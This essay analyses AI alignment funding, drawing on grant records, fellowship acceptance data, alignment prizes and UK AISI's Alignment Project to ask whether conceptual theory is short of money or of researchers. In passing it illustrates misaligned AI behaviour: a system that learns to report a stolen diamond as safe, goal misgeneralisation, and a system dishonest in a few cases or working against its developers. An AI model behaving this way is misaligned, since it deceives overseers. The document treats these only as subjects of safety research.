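Open Philanthropy does accept that theory matters. In its 2025 call, it wrote that many current safety techniques seemed likely to fail once AI systems were far more capable than people, and that techniques that would keep working seemed to need fundamental research and a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. The two sides disagree mainly about which theory to fund. In the call, Open Philanthropy favoured theories that researchers can test on the networks companies train today, which agent foundations mostly can't offer.

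One of Mendel's colleagues also gave some evidence that the organisation had become better at funding theory. Before joining, Mendel had spent most of his time on unusual mathematical ideas. The colleague thought that without him the organisation would have made fewer and weaker grants for theory and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Mendel wrote better descriptions of these subjects for the call, could evaluate proposals faster, and was more comfortable defending them. He funded dozens of projects, many by people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. But the colleague counted theory and interpretability together, so the account doesn't show how much money went to research on agents.

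Grant records show that Open Philanthropy has been willing to pay for some kinds of theory. In November 2022 it recommended $1.25 million over two years for the Alignment Research Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which copies the text of the grant. The center does theoretical research, though it looks for methods that developers could use in existing machine learning systems. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*. The grant was for work on connections between AI safety and computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Neither grant was for agent foundations in the usual sense.

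In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. Resolution's founders, listed in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to alignment. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invited applications from theorists who agree that alignment research has to move quickly.

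Resolution also includes the agent foundations team that Gillen announced, so Coefficient Giving now funds an organisation that does this research. But the grant also pays for experiments and computing, so its size doesn't show the team's budget. The grant suggests that Coefficient Giving will fund theory on a large scale when it trusts the leaders and the theory is part of a broader programme.

Coefficient Giving can also move fast for theorists with exceptional records. According to its account of its expansion, it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, to help him set up an institute. Tsimerman had just won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Hemmadi (2026) reported that the institute will develop precise methods for quantifying AI risks. A Fields medallist is easy to trust, so we can infer little from the speed of his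 grant about how the mathematician with the new definition of corrigibility would fare.

The evidence from 2025 supports the critics' claim that agent foundations was a low priority for the largest funder. Whether it should have been depends on how tractable the research is. Open Philanthropy's admission about its limited expertise weakens its verdict, because a funder that can't tell useful proposals from misguided ones can't be very confident that the useful ones are rare. Still, even non-specialists can see that progress has been slow, which is a fair reason for caution.

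### What would make the offer believable

A funder can say it would fund more good theorists without committing to do so. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, but also that it expected to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Someone deciding whether to spend several years learning agent foundations can't tell from this whether she would get a grant afterwards.

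An open-ended invitation would help her more than one that lasted a few months, which mainly suits people who already have a project in mind. But a funder can withdraw even an open-ended invitation when it needs its staff elsewhere, as happened with the governance call. It would be harder for a funder to quietly drop a promise to spend a fixed amount on theory each year, with people chosen in advance to judge the proposals. Coefficient Giving's donors would also have to agree to this promise, since it advises them and depends on their money. A promised grant is worth little if the donor's money disappears, as it did when FTX collapsed.

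An applicant would also need to know how good she has to be. Coefficient Giving told governance applicants that it would support anything promising enough to clear its general bar, but didn't say where the bar was. In the technical call, agency researchers needed a "strong track record", but it was unclear whether a few respected forum posts would count or they needed published papers. The Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalised examples of borderline grants are much more useful, because an applicant can compare her proposal with them. A funder of theory could publish similar examples based on proposals it narrowly accepted or refused.

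Outsiders would then need a record of decisions to check whether the funder had done what it said. UK AISI has published totals for the first round of the Alignment Project: more than 800 applications, 101 invitations to submit a full proposal, and 60 grantees. For theory proposals, it would help to publish the reasons for rejection too. Suppose a funder received 40 theory proposals and funded five. Its claim that good researchers are scarce would have some support if competent theorists had read the other 35 and found them weak, but very little if the funder had rejected 25 of them because nobody on its staff could judge them.

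Part of the grant to Resolution may already work as a promise of this kind. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, $108 million is base funding and the other $52 million depends on hiring targets and computing needs. If so, Coefficient Giving has set aside money for researchers Resolution hasn't hired yet, but a theorist who prefers to work independently would get none of it.

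## What can acceptance rates and applicant pools show?

Two funds can both accept 20% of applicants even if only one of them is limited by money. Suppose each receives 100 applications and makes 20 grants. At Fund A, only those 20 applicants clear the funding bar. At Fund B, 60 clear it, but the money runs out after the best 20. With a larger budget, Fund B could support more of the remaining 40, while Fund A would have no other applicants above its bar.

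An acceptance rate alone therefore can't show whether research is limited by money or by researchers. That depends on how many applicants meet the funder's standard but get no funding, which is zero at Fund A and 40 at Fund B. Some funders publish their acceptance rates, but the number of qualified applicants they turn down is much harder to find.

A low acceptance rate isn't good evidence of a high bar. FTX's Future Fund accepted about 4% of its applicants in 2022, while the Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 20% in 2023. Yet one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers thought the Future Fund's bar had been, if anything, much lower. The Future Fund had far more money to give and presumably attracted many more applicants with little chance of being funded.

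### Who ends up in the pool

Some good researchers never apply. According to Grantable's *EA Funds*, an entry in a directory of grants, the Long-Term Future Fund used to tell applicants that its staff sometimes met people who hadn't applied because they expected to be rejected. If 20 researchers above the bar don't apply to Fund A, its records won't show them, and its staff will think the field has half as many good researchers as it does. This may be common among theorists, since the largest funder's 2025 call advised them to choose another topic if they could.

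Programmes also encourage applications from people who will probably be rejected. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, by the staff of a programme with about that rate, offers a calculator and argues that low rates discourage people who ought to apply. The arithmetic often favours applying. Someone who spends ten hours on an application with a 3.5% chance of success should apply if she values a place at more than about 286 hours of her time. But if 100 people who fall below the bar take this advice and apply to Fund A, its acceptance rate drops from 20% to 10%, even though the number of good researchers in the field has not changed.

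The same person can also appear in many applicant pools. MATS, a large AI safety fellowship that pairs newer researchers with mentors, has a general application that takes about four hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) advised applicants to polish their answers to it, because most other fellowships ask similar questions and the answers mostly transfer. Suppose 100 people all apply to the same five programmes, and each programme accepts four of them, with no one accepted twice. Each programme's acceptance rate is 4%, but 20% of the applicants get a place.

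Funders sometimes forward applications to other funders. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, it passed almost all its applications, with the applicants' consent, to Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors choose from one list, so the same proposal can count as an application to both. The overlap between funders may have been small in earlier years. In 2023, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy guessed that only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

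Funders start counting applicants at different stages of the selection process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds already had a speculation grant, so most of the sorting had happened before the main round. The first round of the Alignment Project funded about 7% of applicants, or 59% of those it invited to write a full proposal, based on the totals in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

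Acceptance rates also depend on how a funder counts withdrawn applications. One manager's quick count of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications in 2023 included withdrawn ones in the total, though he thought people often withdrew because someone else had funded them. An acceptance rate based on that total counts researchers who found funding elsewhere as if they had been rejected.

Many programmes also set the bar to fit the number of places, as the Long-Term Future Fund adjusts its bar to its budget. When MATS chose mentors for one of its programmes, it set its cut-offs at 5 and 7 out of 10 partly because it wanted 80 fellows. The number of applicants above such a bar will roughly match the available places or money, whatever the state of the field.

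A fund that applicants approach late also faces what economists call adverse selection, because other funders have already turned down most of the people it sees. Suppose a field has 100 good applicants and 100 weak ones, and a fund's staff misjudge one in ten of each. If they see everyone, they approve 90 good applicants and 10 weak ones, so 10% of their approvals are mistakes. If a richer funder has already taken 80 of the good applicants, the same staff with the same error rate approve 18 good applicants and 10 weak ones, so over a third of their approvals are mistakes. Even a count of unfunded applicants who seem good enough to fund can therefore be too high.

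Another funder not funding a project is evidence against it only if that funder looked at the proposal. In the same 2023 discussion, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker advised against concluding much from Open Philanthropy not having funded a project, because its grantmakers were very short of time and it had no open applications for technical safety research.

### The grants that one fund held back

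The Long-Term Future Fund's records are unusually informative because its managers explained what they did with good applications they couldn't afford to fund. A manager who joined in January 2022 told prospective applicants that a lack of great applications held the fund back far more than a lack of money did. Within about 18 months, the fund was asking for donations.

The table compares two periods, using the payout reports *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The monthly figures are calculated from the reports' totals and averages. Desk rejections are applications that staff turn down without a full evaluation, often because the applications are unrelated to the fund's purpose.

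| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% (159 of 825) |
| Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% (159 of 672) |
| Applications per month | about 74 | 75 |
| Grants paid per month | about 20 | about 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant paid | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |

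The acceptance rate halved because the fund had less to spend and made fewer grants, of about the same size. It received about the same number of applications each month, and the share of hopeless applications did not rise. Staff desk-rejected about a quarter of applications in the earlier period and 19% in the later one.

The published 37.4% acceptance rate doesn't match the number of grants paid. The monthly averages imply about 1,190 applications over those 16 months, so a 37.4% rate would mean about 445 grants, but the fund paid 327. Unpaid grants probably don't explain much of the gap, because the fund had paid out $12.16 million of the $13.0 million it had recommended. The published rate may leave out applications that were withdrawn or still undecided. If we divide grants paid by applications received in both periods, the rate fell from about 28% to 17%, which is a large drop but less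 than a halving.

The best evidence is a decision that Bergal and colleagues described in the summer of 2023. The fund was spending about $1 million a month to maintain its bar for grants, and on 3 July it had just under $1 million in reserve, so it put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above the bar on hold. Bergal, who chaired the fund, expected to make several of these grants after the fundraising ended. The applicants had passed the fund's test and were waiting only for money, so they belong in the same group as the 40 at Fund B. Bergal and colleagues give the share of grants on hold but not the number of applicants.

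By September, the fund had raised its bar for grants. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, explained that it was holding grants that were above its old bar but below its current one, and was trying to refer them to other funders. Counting only applicants above the current bar would make the shortfall look smaller, although the applicants hadn't changed and most of them presumably still had no funding.

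Raising a fund's bar can cut its acceptance rate by more than half, even if the applicants stay the same. As a rough calculation, suppose 40 of 100 applications would have got grants at the fund's bar in early 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the higher bar it adopted late that year would have ruled out 28% of earlier grants. Ruling out the same share here would leave 29 grants, and holding back the bottom 40% of those would leave 17. The acceptance rate would fall from 40% to 17%, about as much as it fell in the published figures.

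The shortage eased within months. Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and they gave enough to claim it all. By spring 2024 the bar for funding was back to about its early 2023 level. Zhang and colleagues told donors that the fund would now narrowly accept proposals like those it had narrowly rejected. The fund could have rejected a borderline application in September and accepted the same one in April.

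Better applicants had also added to the shortage. In an appeal that a participant quoted in the September discussion, the fund blamed it partly on the many people finishing MATS who wanted money to continue their research. Their applications were urgent and better than usual. If so, the acceptance rate fell partly because the supply of researchers had improved.

Some recent evidence also suggests that good small projects still outnumber the grants available to them. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* set out how the Long-Term Future Fund would spend its last $3.7 million or so. About $2.8 million would go to existing applications and similar projects, and the managers didn't expect to lower their bar much to spend it. When EA Funds announced the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, it wrote that the field could use several times the new fund's starting grant of about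 $1 million. EA Funds staff were raising money at the time, so they had a reason to be optimistic. They also thought the field was mainly short of organisations able to hire people and run projects.

According to its records, the fund couldn't pay for everyone it thought worth funding in 2023, but the records don't show how many of the people waiting for funding were theorists.

### Why fellowships reject so many people and still have empty places

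Many researchers first face a selection committee when they apply to a fellowship, which trains them for a few months, usually with a mentor. Pivotal, which runs one, says that it accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. MATS says it accepts about 4–7%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3%. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish such programmes in 2026.

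Those numbers are only compatible if people apply many times. If the average acceptance rate were 5%, 2,000 to 2,500 places would mean 40,000 to 50,000 applications. If each applicant tried five programmes, they would come from 8,000 to 10,000 people, and about a quarter of those people would get a place, assuming nobody took two. The true number of applications per person could be quite different, but a person's chance of entering the field is better than the acceptance rate at any one fellowship suggests.

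The same review reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that far more people apply for fellowships, courses and projects than organisations can accept. Both can be true. A programme with 40 places could receive 1,000 applications and find only 30 applicants who meet its standards. It would then accept 3% of applicants and still have ten empty places.

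Empty places are the best evidence from fellowships that researchers are scarce, since a programme with unfilled places presumably has the money to fill them. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how accurately the programme chooses fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Its author thinks programmes probably lose many promising people for fairly random reasons. If so, some of the 970 rejected applicants could have filled some of those ten places.

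Totals for a whole programme can also mislead, because the empty places may be in a different subject from the applicants who are turned away. For example, a programme might have 20 mentors who can each take two fellows. If five mentors can't find anyone, ten places stay empty, but a theorist with six good applicants still has to turn four away. The programme's total would suggest a lack of applicants and miss the shortage of places in theoretical research.

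The review's figures on acceptance rates and unused places come from its author's research, which was unpublished when the review appeared. They cover fellowships in general, not conceptual work specifically. According to the review, most fellows are quite junior, and organisations struggle more to find experienced people who can supervise them.

Fellows face further selection after they finish, because they need a job or a grant to carry on. The review cites MATS's report that 80% of its earlier fellows went on to work in AI safety, but suggests that less prestigious programmes may do worse. If that figure holds for theorists, the hard part is getting into a programme, and few people drop out afterwards for lack of money. But the 80% would also include theorists who left conceptual research for experimental work because they couldn't find a post in theory.

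### Theory applicants at MATS

The most relevant figures for conceptual research come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 programme. Applicants ticked whichever of five tracks interested them, including theory. A language model first screened out clearly unsuitable applicants. Language models then scored the rest, and those with high enough scores could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. Those near the top received offers, and the other ranked applicants went on a waiting list.

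| Track ticked | Applied | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place | Ranked but not offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 40 |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 39 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Everyone, counted once | 2,203 | 189 | 126 | 63 |

About 5% of the people who ticked the theory track got an offer, close to the 6% for the empirical track. But mentors ranked 11% of the theory applicants and 9% of the empirical ones. Among those ranked, 48% of the theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% of the empirical applicants. The 39 people in the last column are the closest these records come to a count of theorists who were good enough but got no offer.

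They are probably not all theorists, however. The tracks overlap, and *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, by someone who applied for the following programme, describes ticking both empirical and theory as typical for people interested in technical work. In the table, 107 of the 126 people with offers had ticked the empirical track and 19 had not. At least 17 of the 36 successful theory applicants must therefore have ticked the empirical track too, and they may have joined mentors who run experiments. By the same reasoning, at least 16 of the 39 who missed out had also ticked it.

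The track is broader than conceptual alignment research. MATS includes agent foundations and formal models of trust in it, but also the theory of interpretability and questions about the welfare of AI systems. So anywhere from none to about 20 of the people on the waiting list could have wanted to do agent foundations, or slightly more if some of those who ticked both tracks mainly wanted theory. The field employs a few dozen people, so even ten more would be a lot.

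An applicant whom a mentor ranked wouldn't necessarily clear a funder's bar, since the mentor may add a few names in case his favourites decline. An extra place needs a mentor's time as well as money, so we can't tell from the waiting list which ran out. But the list does make it harder to argue that MATS turned away the remaining theory applicants simply because none were any good.

The waiting list also omits people whom no mentor considered. Between the first screening and the mentors' review, the pool lost 1,187 of its 1,991 applicants, mostly because MATS wanted to reduce it to a size that mentors could read. A companion analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (also unsigned), suggests that the scoring identified the weakest applicants well, since mentors rarely ranked people who had barely passed it. Scores predicted performance in the programme much less well. In three earlier cohorts, the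 information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Results on one coding test strongly predicted admission but had almost no relation to those ratings.

This result suggests that some of the rejected applicants would have done as well as some of those admitted. Coding ability may still matter, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, and a weak coder who got in probably had other strengths.

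The companion analysis nevertheless suggests a shortage of strong applicants. Fellows' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even after MATS changed how it chose them, and MATS (2026) concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the scoring method does. Another explanation is that mentors judge fellows against others they have met recently, which would keep the average about the same whether or not fellows were improving.

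The number of applicants has grown. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh, 1,454 for the eighth, 1,296 for the ninth and 2,210 for the tenth. The recorded share with doctorates fell from 28% to 8% between the ninth and tenth cohorts, which may mean that the growth came mostly from less experienced people. But the education percentages for the tenth cohort add up to only 75%, so a quarter of applicants have no recorded level of education, and the fall may largely be an error in the data.

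Some of these people had also applied before. Returning applicants do better than newcomers, mainly because more of them get through the early stages. They may have improved, or perhaps only the stronger ones try again. Either way, someone rejected in 2025 and admitted in 2026 appears in the records as both a rejection and an admission. To find out how many good people the field loses, we would have to follow the rejected applicants who never reapply.

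### The missing figures

None of the reports from the Long-Term Future Fund or UK AISI gives acceptance rates by research area. UK AISI says that its 60 projects include work in mathematics and learning theory, but doesn't say how many applications in those subjects it rejected. When a donor asked the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 how it divided its grants between causes, a manager replied that he had no good breakdown and didn't know the acceptance rates for smaller areas.

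The fund did publish a database of its grants. It made more than 820 between 2017 and its closure, worth just under $35 million in total. One grant of $100,000 paid half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. But the database lists only successful applications, so it can't show the acceptance rate. If it listed 20 grants for agent foundations, the fund might have received 22 applications for that work or 200.

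In *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, a forum post about risks other than AI and pandemics, an applicant couldn't find any recent grants for work on those risks. The applicant knew several people who had applied for such grants, so a lack of applications didn't explain the gap. But without the rejected proposals, the applicant couldn't tell whether the fund had ruled out the subject or judged each project to be weak.

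The Transformative AI Fund has promised better reporting, and EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports with totals for each cause area, starting before the end of 2026. But if technical AI safety counts as one area, the totals will combine a few theory proposals with a much larger number of experimental ones, and readers won't be able to separate them.

To find out whether money or researchers limit conceptual work, we would need a list of all the theory proposals that funders received in a year, with each applicant counted once. Each proposal would need a score against a standard that didn't change with budgets, and a stated reason if it was not funded. Theorists could then rescore a sample of the rejected proposals without knowing the original decisions.

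Lightcone Commons is well placed to produce most of this. Its evaluators rank proposals by priority, several donors use the same rankings, and the first round should distribute between $15 million and $25 million. If its staff labelled the proposals by subject and published where in the rankings funding stopped, anyone could count the theory proposals just below the cutoff. The data would still leave out people who never applied. To learn about them, someone would have to ask mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who had considered this research why they decided against it.

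## When new money was offered, did new researchers come?

Another way to learn about people who never apply is to offer money for a particular kind of work and count who turns up. Prizes and special calls are rough experiments of this kind. They have no control group, so nobody knows who would have done the work anyway, and they bring publicity as well as money. It also matters who the entrants are and what they do next. If 40 people enter a contest, but 35 already work in the field and the other five leave when it ends, the contest has added no researchers.

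### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize is a useful case because it was for conceptual work and ran four times in just over a year. Entrants published technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment, and the organisers paid prizes for the best ones.

The first round opened in November 2017 with $5,000 in prize money. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *From Announcement* that the entries were "much more than we dared to hope for, in both quantity and quality", and they raised the total to $15,000. One of the six winners, Caspar Oesterheld, had studied which decision theories would arise in environments such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In the first round's *Announcement*, the judges called his approach new and his results interesting.

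The fourth round paid more and attracted far fewer people, according to the results that Mowshowitz and Slepnev published in *Announcement*.

| | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 |
| Entries | over 40 | 10 |
| Prizes | 6 | 4 |
| Total paid | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Average paid per entry | under $375 | $2,000 |

The average payment per entry rose more than fivefold, but the number of entries fell by at least three-quarters. The organisers had noticed a drop before the fourth round and kept that round open for five and a half months in case people needed longer to write. Mowshowitz and Slepnev then ended the prize because participation had slowed from round to round, although they thought the prize had stimulated a lot of good work.

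Participants had several explanations. A commenter on the fourth round's *Announcement* suggested that about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on, then given up because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with. The commenter had felt this way in the second round. Other explanations were that the novelty had worn off, and that the first round may have drawn on ideas people had been thinking about for years, which they could only write up once.

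The prize was also a poor substitute for a salary. One person hadn't entered because they thought a competitive entry would probably take about a month. In the fourth round, a month's work would have earned $2,000 on average, and most entries earned nothing. The same person thought that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to concentrate on the contest. A participant corrected them, saying they had developed their entry in their spare time while doing coursework and research on molecule design.

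So the prize mostly tested whether people who already had the time would write something, not whether a dependable income would bring them into the field. The money hardly mattered to some winners. One, commenting on the second round's *Announcement*, agreed with an earlier participant that the recognition was more important.

The quality of entries didn't fall with their number. In the fourth round, Demski and Garrabrant won one of the two $7,500 first prizes for *Embedded Agency*, which people in the field still recommend. Ryan Carey won a smaller prize for work on corrigibility. But Demski and Garrabrant were already alignment researchers, so their prize recognized excellent work without bringing new people into the field.

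Alexander Turner won the other first prize, for a way of penalising an AI system's impact on the world, and he did stay in alignment. According to the grants listed by Bergal and colleagues, the Long-Term Future Fund backed his plan in 2019 for a thesis on "limited agent foundations", which covered corrigibility. It gave him about $30,000 in each of the next three years. By 2023 it had approved $220,000 for a year of research that included looking inside systems trained by reinforcement learning, and had made a separate grant to his team for work on steering a model by altering its internal activity. Turner's later work was much more experimental, so a prize for conceptual research can help bring someone into alignment who later moves away from conceptual work. The prize also can't fully explain Turner's career, since he was already doing the research when he won.

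### Contests and grants with a set question

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report the information it has. Suppose a system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. It may have inferred that a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. If people see only the camera picture and reward answers that look right to them, the system can learn to report that the diamond is still there. Entrants proposed ways to train the system to give the true answer.

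The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for a retreat where the winners could meet each other and professional alignment researchers. (Bergal and colleagues give the cost as $72,000 in one place and $54,543 in another.) Bergal reasoned that the winners were presumably unusually likely to be able to contribute, and that such retreats had a strong record of getting people more involved. If she was right, the contest was mainly a way to find people, and meeting researchers afterward gave them a reason to stay. But these were reasons for making the grant, and they don't show how many winners took up alignment research.

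The AI Alignment Awards were closer to agent foundations. They offered prizes for work on the shutdown problem, which is central to corrigibility, and on goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its developers intended. For example, a system trained in mazes where the exit is always beside a green door may learn to look for green doors instead of the exit.

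Predefined questions like these make it easier for newcomers to start. A philosopher or an economist can begin thinking about the off switch after an afternoon's reading. But much of agent foundations consists of finding the right question. Even if a contest on the off switch drew many excellent entries, it wouldn't show how many people can find the right questions themselves.

More recently, a grantmaker offered small grants for research on corrigibility, mainly in the hope of changing people's careers. According to *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, if $25,000 moved someone from making AI more capable to making it aligned, the career change would matter far more than the funded project. But the grantmaker warns that most people don't change path easily, and that those who do tend to move on again later.

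If one recipient in ten stayed, each new researcher would cost $250,000, the same as in the earlier training example with two trainees in five reaching the bar. The grantmaker's favourite candidates already seem eager to work on alignment full time. They are the most likely to stay, but also the most likely to have entered the field even without the grant.

### Eight hundred applications in six weeks

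The UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger test. Its Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, and its first-round deadline was 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Successful applicants could receive £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing time and advice from the institute's researchers.

The institute was looking for newcomers. In its notice for *The Alignment Project*, the government welcomed people who were beginning to explore the subject and said the problem needed experts from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI reported that the 800-odd applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Even if some proposals were weak or speculative, that is a very large response for a six-week call.

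The institute's staff judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, innovation and actionability, and on the team's ability. They considered about one in eight good enough to develop further. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, described about 100 of the proposals as very promising and appealed for another £13–17 million to fund them. He was trying to attract donors, so he had a reason to describe the proposals favorably. Still, if his description was fair, the project was limited by money at that point.

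After the appeal, new partners joined and the total rose by £12 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This filled most of the gap, but the project funded only 60 of the 100 proposals. Irving's figures imply that all 100 would have cost roughly £28–32 million, or about £300,000 each, while the 60 grants averaged about £450,000. The successful projects may have grown as they developed, or Irving may have expected reviewers to reject some proposals at the second stage. UK AISI didn't say in its announcement how many of the last 41 rejections were for lack of money.

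The quality of applications also depended partly on the help the institute gave after people applied. A researcher spent four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its full application, and staff worked with applicants on their budgets and on the argument for how the project would help. A mathematician with a good technique but little idea of what alignment needs could therefore produce a fundable proposal. A funder that judged only the first drafts would have seen fewer good applicants.

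### Who got the money

Several of the grants went to established academics from other fields. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are using economic theory about rules, incentives and information to study questions such as what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget, since developers can control its memory in ways that nobody can control a person's. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

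Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two theory projects by three other Stanford professors. Benjamin Van Roy is developing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. He is also working with John Duchi and Ramesh Johari on what data an agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences. In Canada, CIFAR (2026), a research organisation that helped pay for the Alignment Project, announced grants to Zhijing Jin and Linglong Kong. Jin will use game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour among groups of AI agents, and Kong will study the statistics of training away behaviours that resist correction.

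Other grantees already worked on AI safety. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, received money for a system designed not to have goals of its own. ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) announced awards to researchers including the leader of a group on safe and steerable AI agents. Grants like these may have expanded existing work, which is valuable but doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

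UK AISI didn't break down the 60 projects or the £27 million by subject in its announcement. The examples show that theory got a real share of the money, but not how large a share. Any figure would also depend on what counts as theory. The Stanford training project, for instance, starts from a mathematical idea, but much of its work will be testing that idea on large models.

It is too early to judge most of the results. One early paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), acknowledges a grant from the institute and comments from Duchi and Johari. It appeared about a month after the awards became public, so much of the research was probably under way before the grant. This is a reason for caution about counting grant recipients as new researchers. A grant for a project an academic has already begun may help her do it faster or better, but it hasn't persuaded her to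 enter the field.

### Did the project leave out agent foundations?

plex, who wanted the Alignment Project to add agent foundations to its priorities, argued in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* that the existing ones mostly avoided the hard part of alignment and that some of them were close to ordinary work on making AI more capable. The criticism was tentative, since plex hadn't seen many of the grants and thought there was a decent chance that the project was one of the best funders around.

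The published list partly supports this. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has 11 areas, including complexity theory, economic theory, cognitive science and interpretability. None is called agent foundations, but the last of the eight parts of the institute's *Learning Theory* is "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations", and its questions are familiar ones in that field. The institute asks for a formal language for reasoning about agents with limited computing power that must simultaneously learn how the world works and how to act in it. It also wants guarantees that still hold when the agent is part of its environment and the environment can change the agent. It recommends work by Kosoy and Garrabrant, and cites *Embedded Agency*.

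Another question on the same list comes from Kosoy's research and concerns an agent's regret, the reward it misses by not knowing the best way to act from the start. A good learning algorithm normally guarantees that regret per step shrinks towards zero, since early mistakes matter less over time. This guarantee fails if a mistake can be permanent. Suppose an agent has one chance to enter one of 1,000 passwords. The right one earns a point on every later step, and any other locks the agent out for good. An agent that guesses will be locked out 999 times in 1,000, and its regret will then stay at one point per step. UK AISI asks whether an algorithm can still give useful guarantees in worlds with such traps, even when the real world isn't one of the possibilities the agent considered.

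The project did include agent foundations, but it gave the subject a small place and described it in the terms of learning theory. The agent foundations part contains no question about an agent that accepts shutdown. It also lists the problem of agents inside their own worlds among questions on which the institute knew of no prior work, although it cites *Embedded Agency* there. A theorist who has worked on that problem for years might reasonably wonder whether the people reading her proposal would know the subject.

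She could still have applied, because UK AISI invited proposals that addressed its broad goals without matching any listed problem. It also warned applicants not to treat the more detailed sections as more important, since the extra detail mostly reflected what its own teams had worked on. The institute had organised the list by academic discipline to attract outside experts, and had chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Agent foundations developed largely inside that community and has no university departments of its own, so it was likely to fit poorly into such a list.

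### Why complexity theorists are easier to recruit

Researchers in established disciplines can respond quickly to new money because they already have salaries, students and methods. Complexity theorists, for example, have long studied how someone with little computing power can check claims made by someone with much more. Alignment researchers use similar ideas to study debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer and a less capable judge decides between them.

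Some of these methods come with a proof that the system will be honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in 10,000 and the system makes a million decisions, it could be dishonest in 100 of them, and one might be enough to cause a disaster. UK AISI asks how to limit what the system can do in those remaining cases. A complexity theorist can start on this question with techniques she already has and without leaving her university. If the project fails, she can go back to her old subject.

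Someone entering agent foundations usually gives up more than the complexity theorist does, because the field has few jobs and no agreed methods, and a few years of unsuccessful work may not count for much elsewhere. The same grant is therefore much less attractive to her. Economists have found that when scientists are offered money to change topic, the size of the change in topic matters a good deal.

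In an October 2025 keynote, published as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving described two possible worlds. In one, alignment is a security problem, and developers must assume that the AI system may be working against them. In the other, it is a search for training methods that reliably converge on good behaviour. He didn't think anyone knew which one we are in. The first seems to call for cryptographers and complexity theorists, and the second for people who study learning, so the Alignment Project had good reasons to recruit from both groups. But the institute also accepts that alignment needs a way to state what an agent should believe, want and do. Even if many researchers are available for the first two kinds of work, that doesn't imply that many are available for this third kind.

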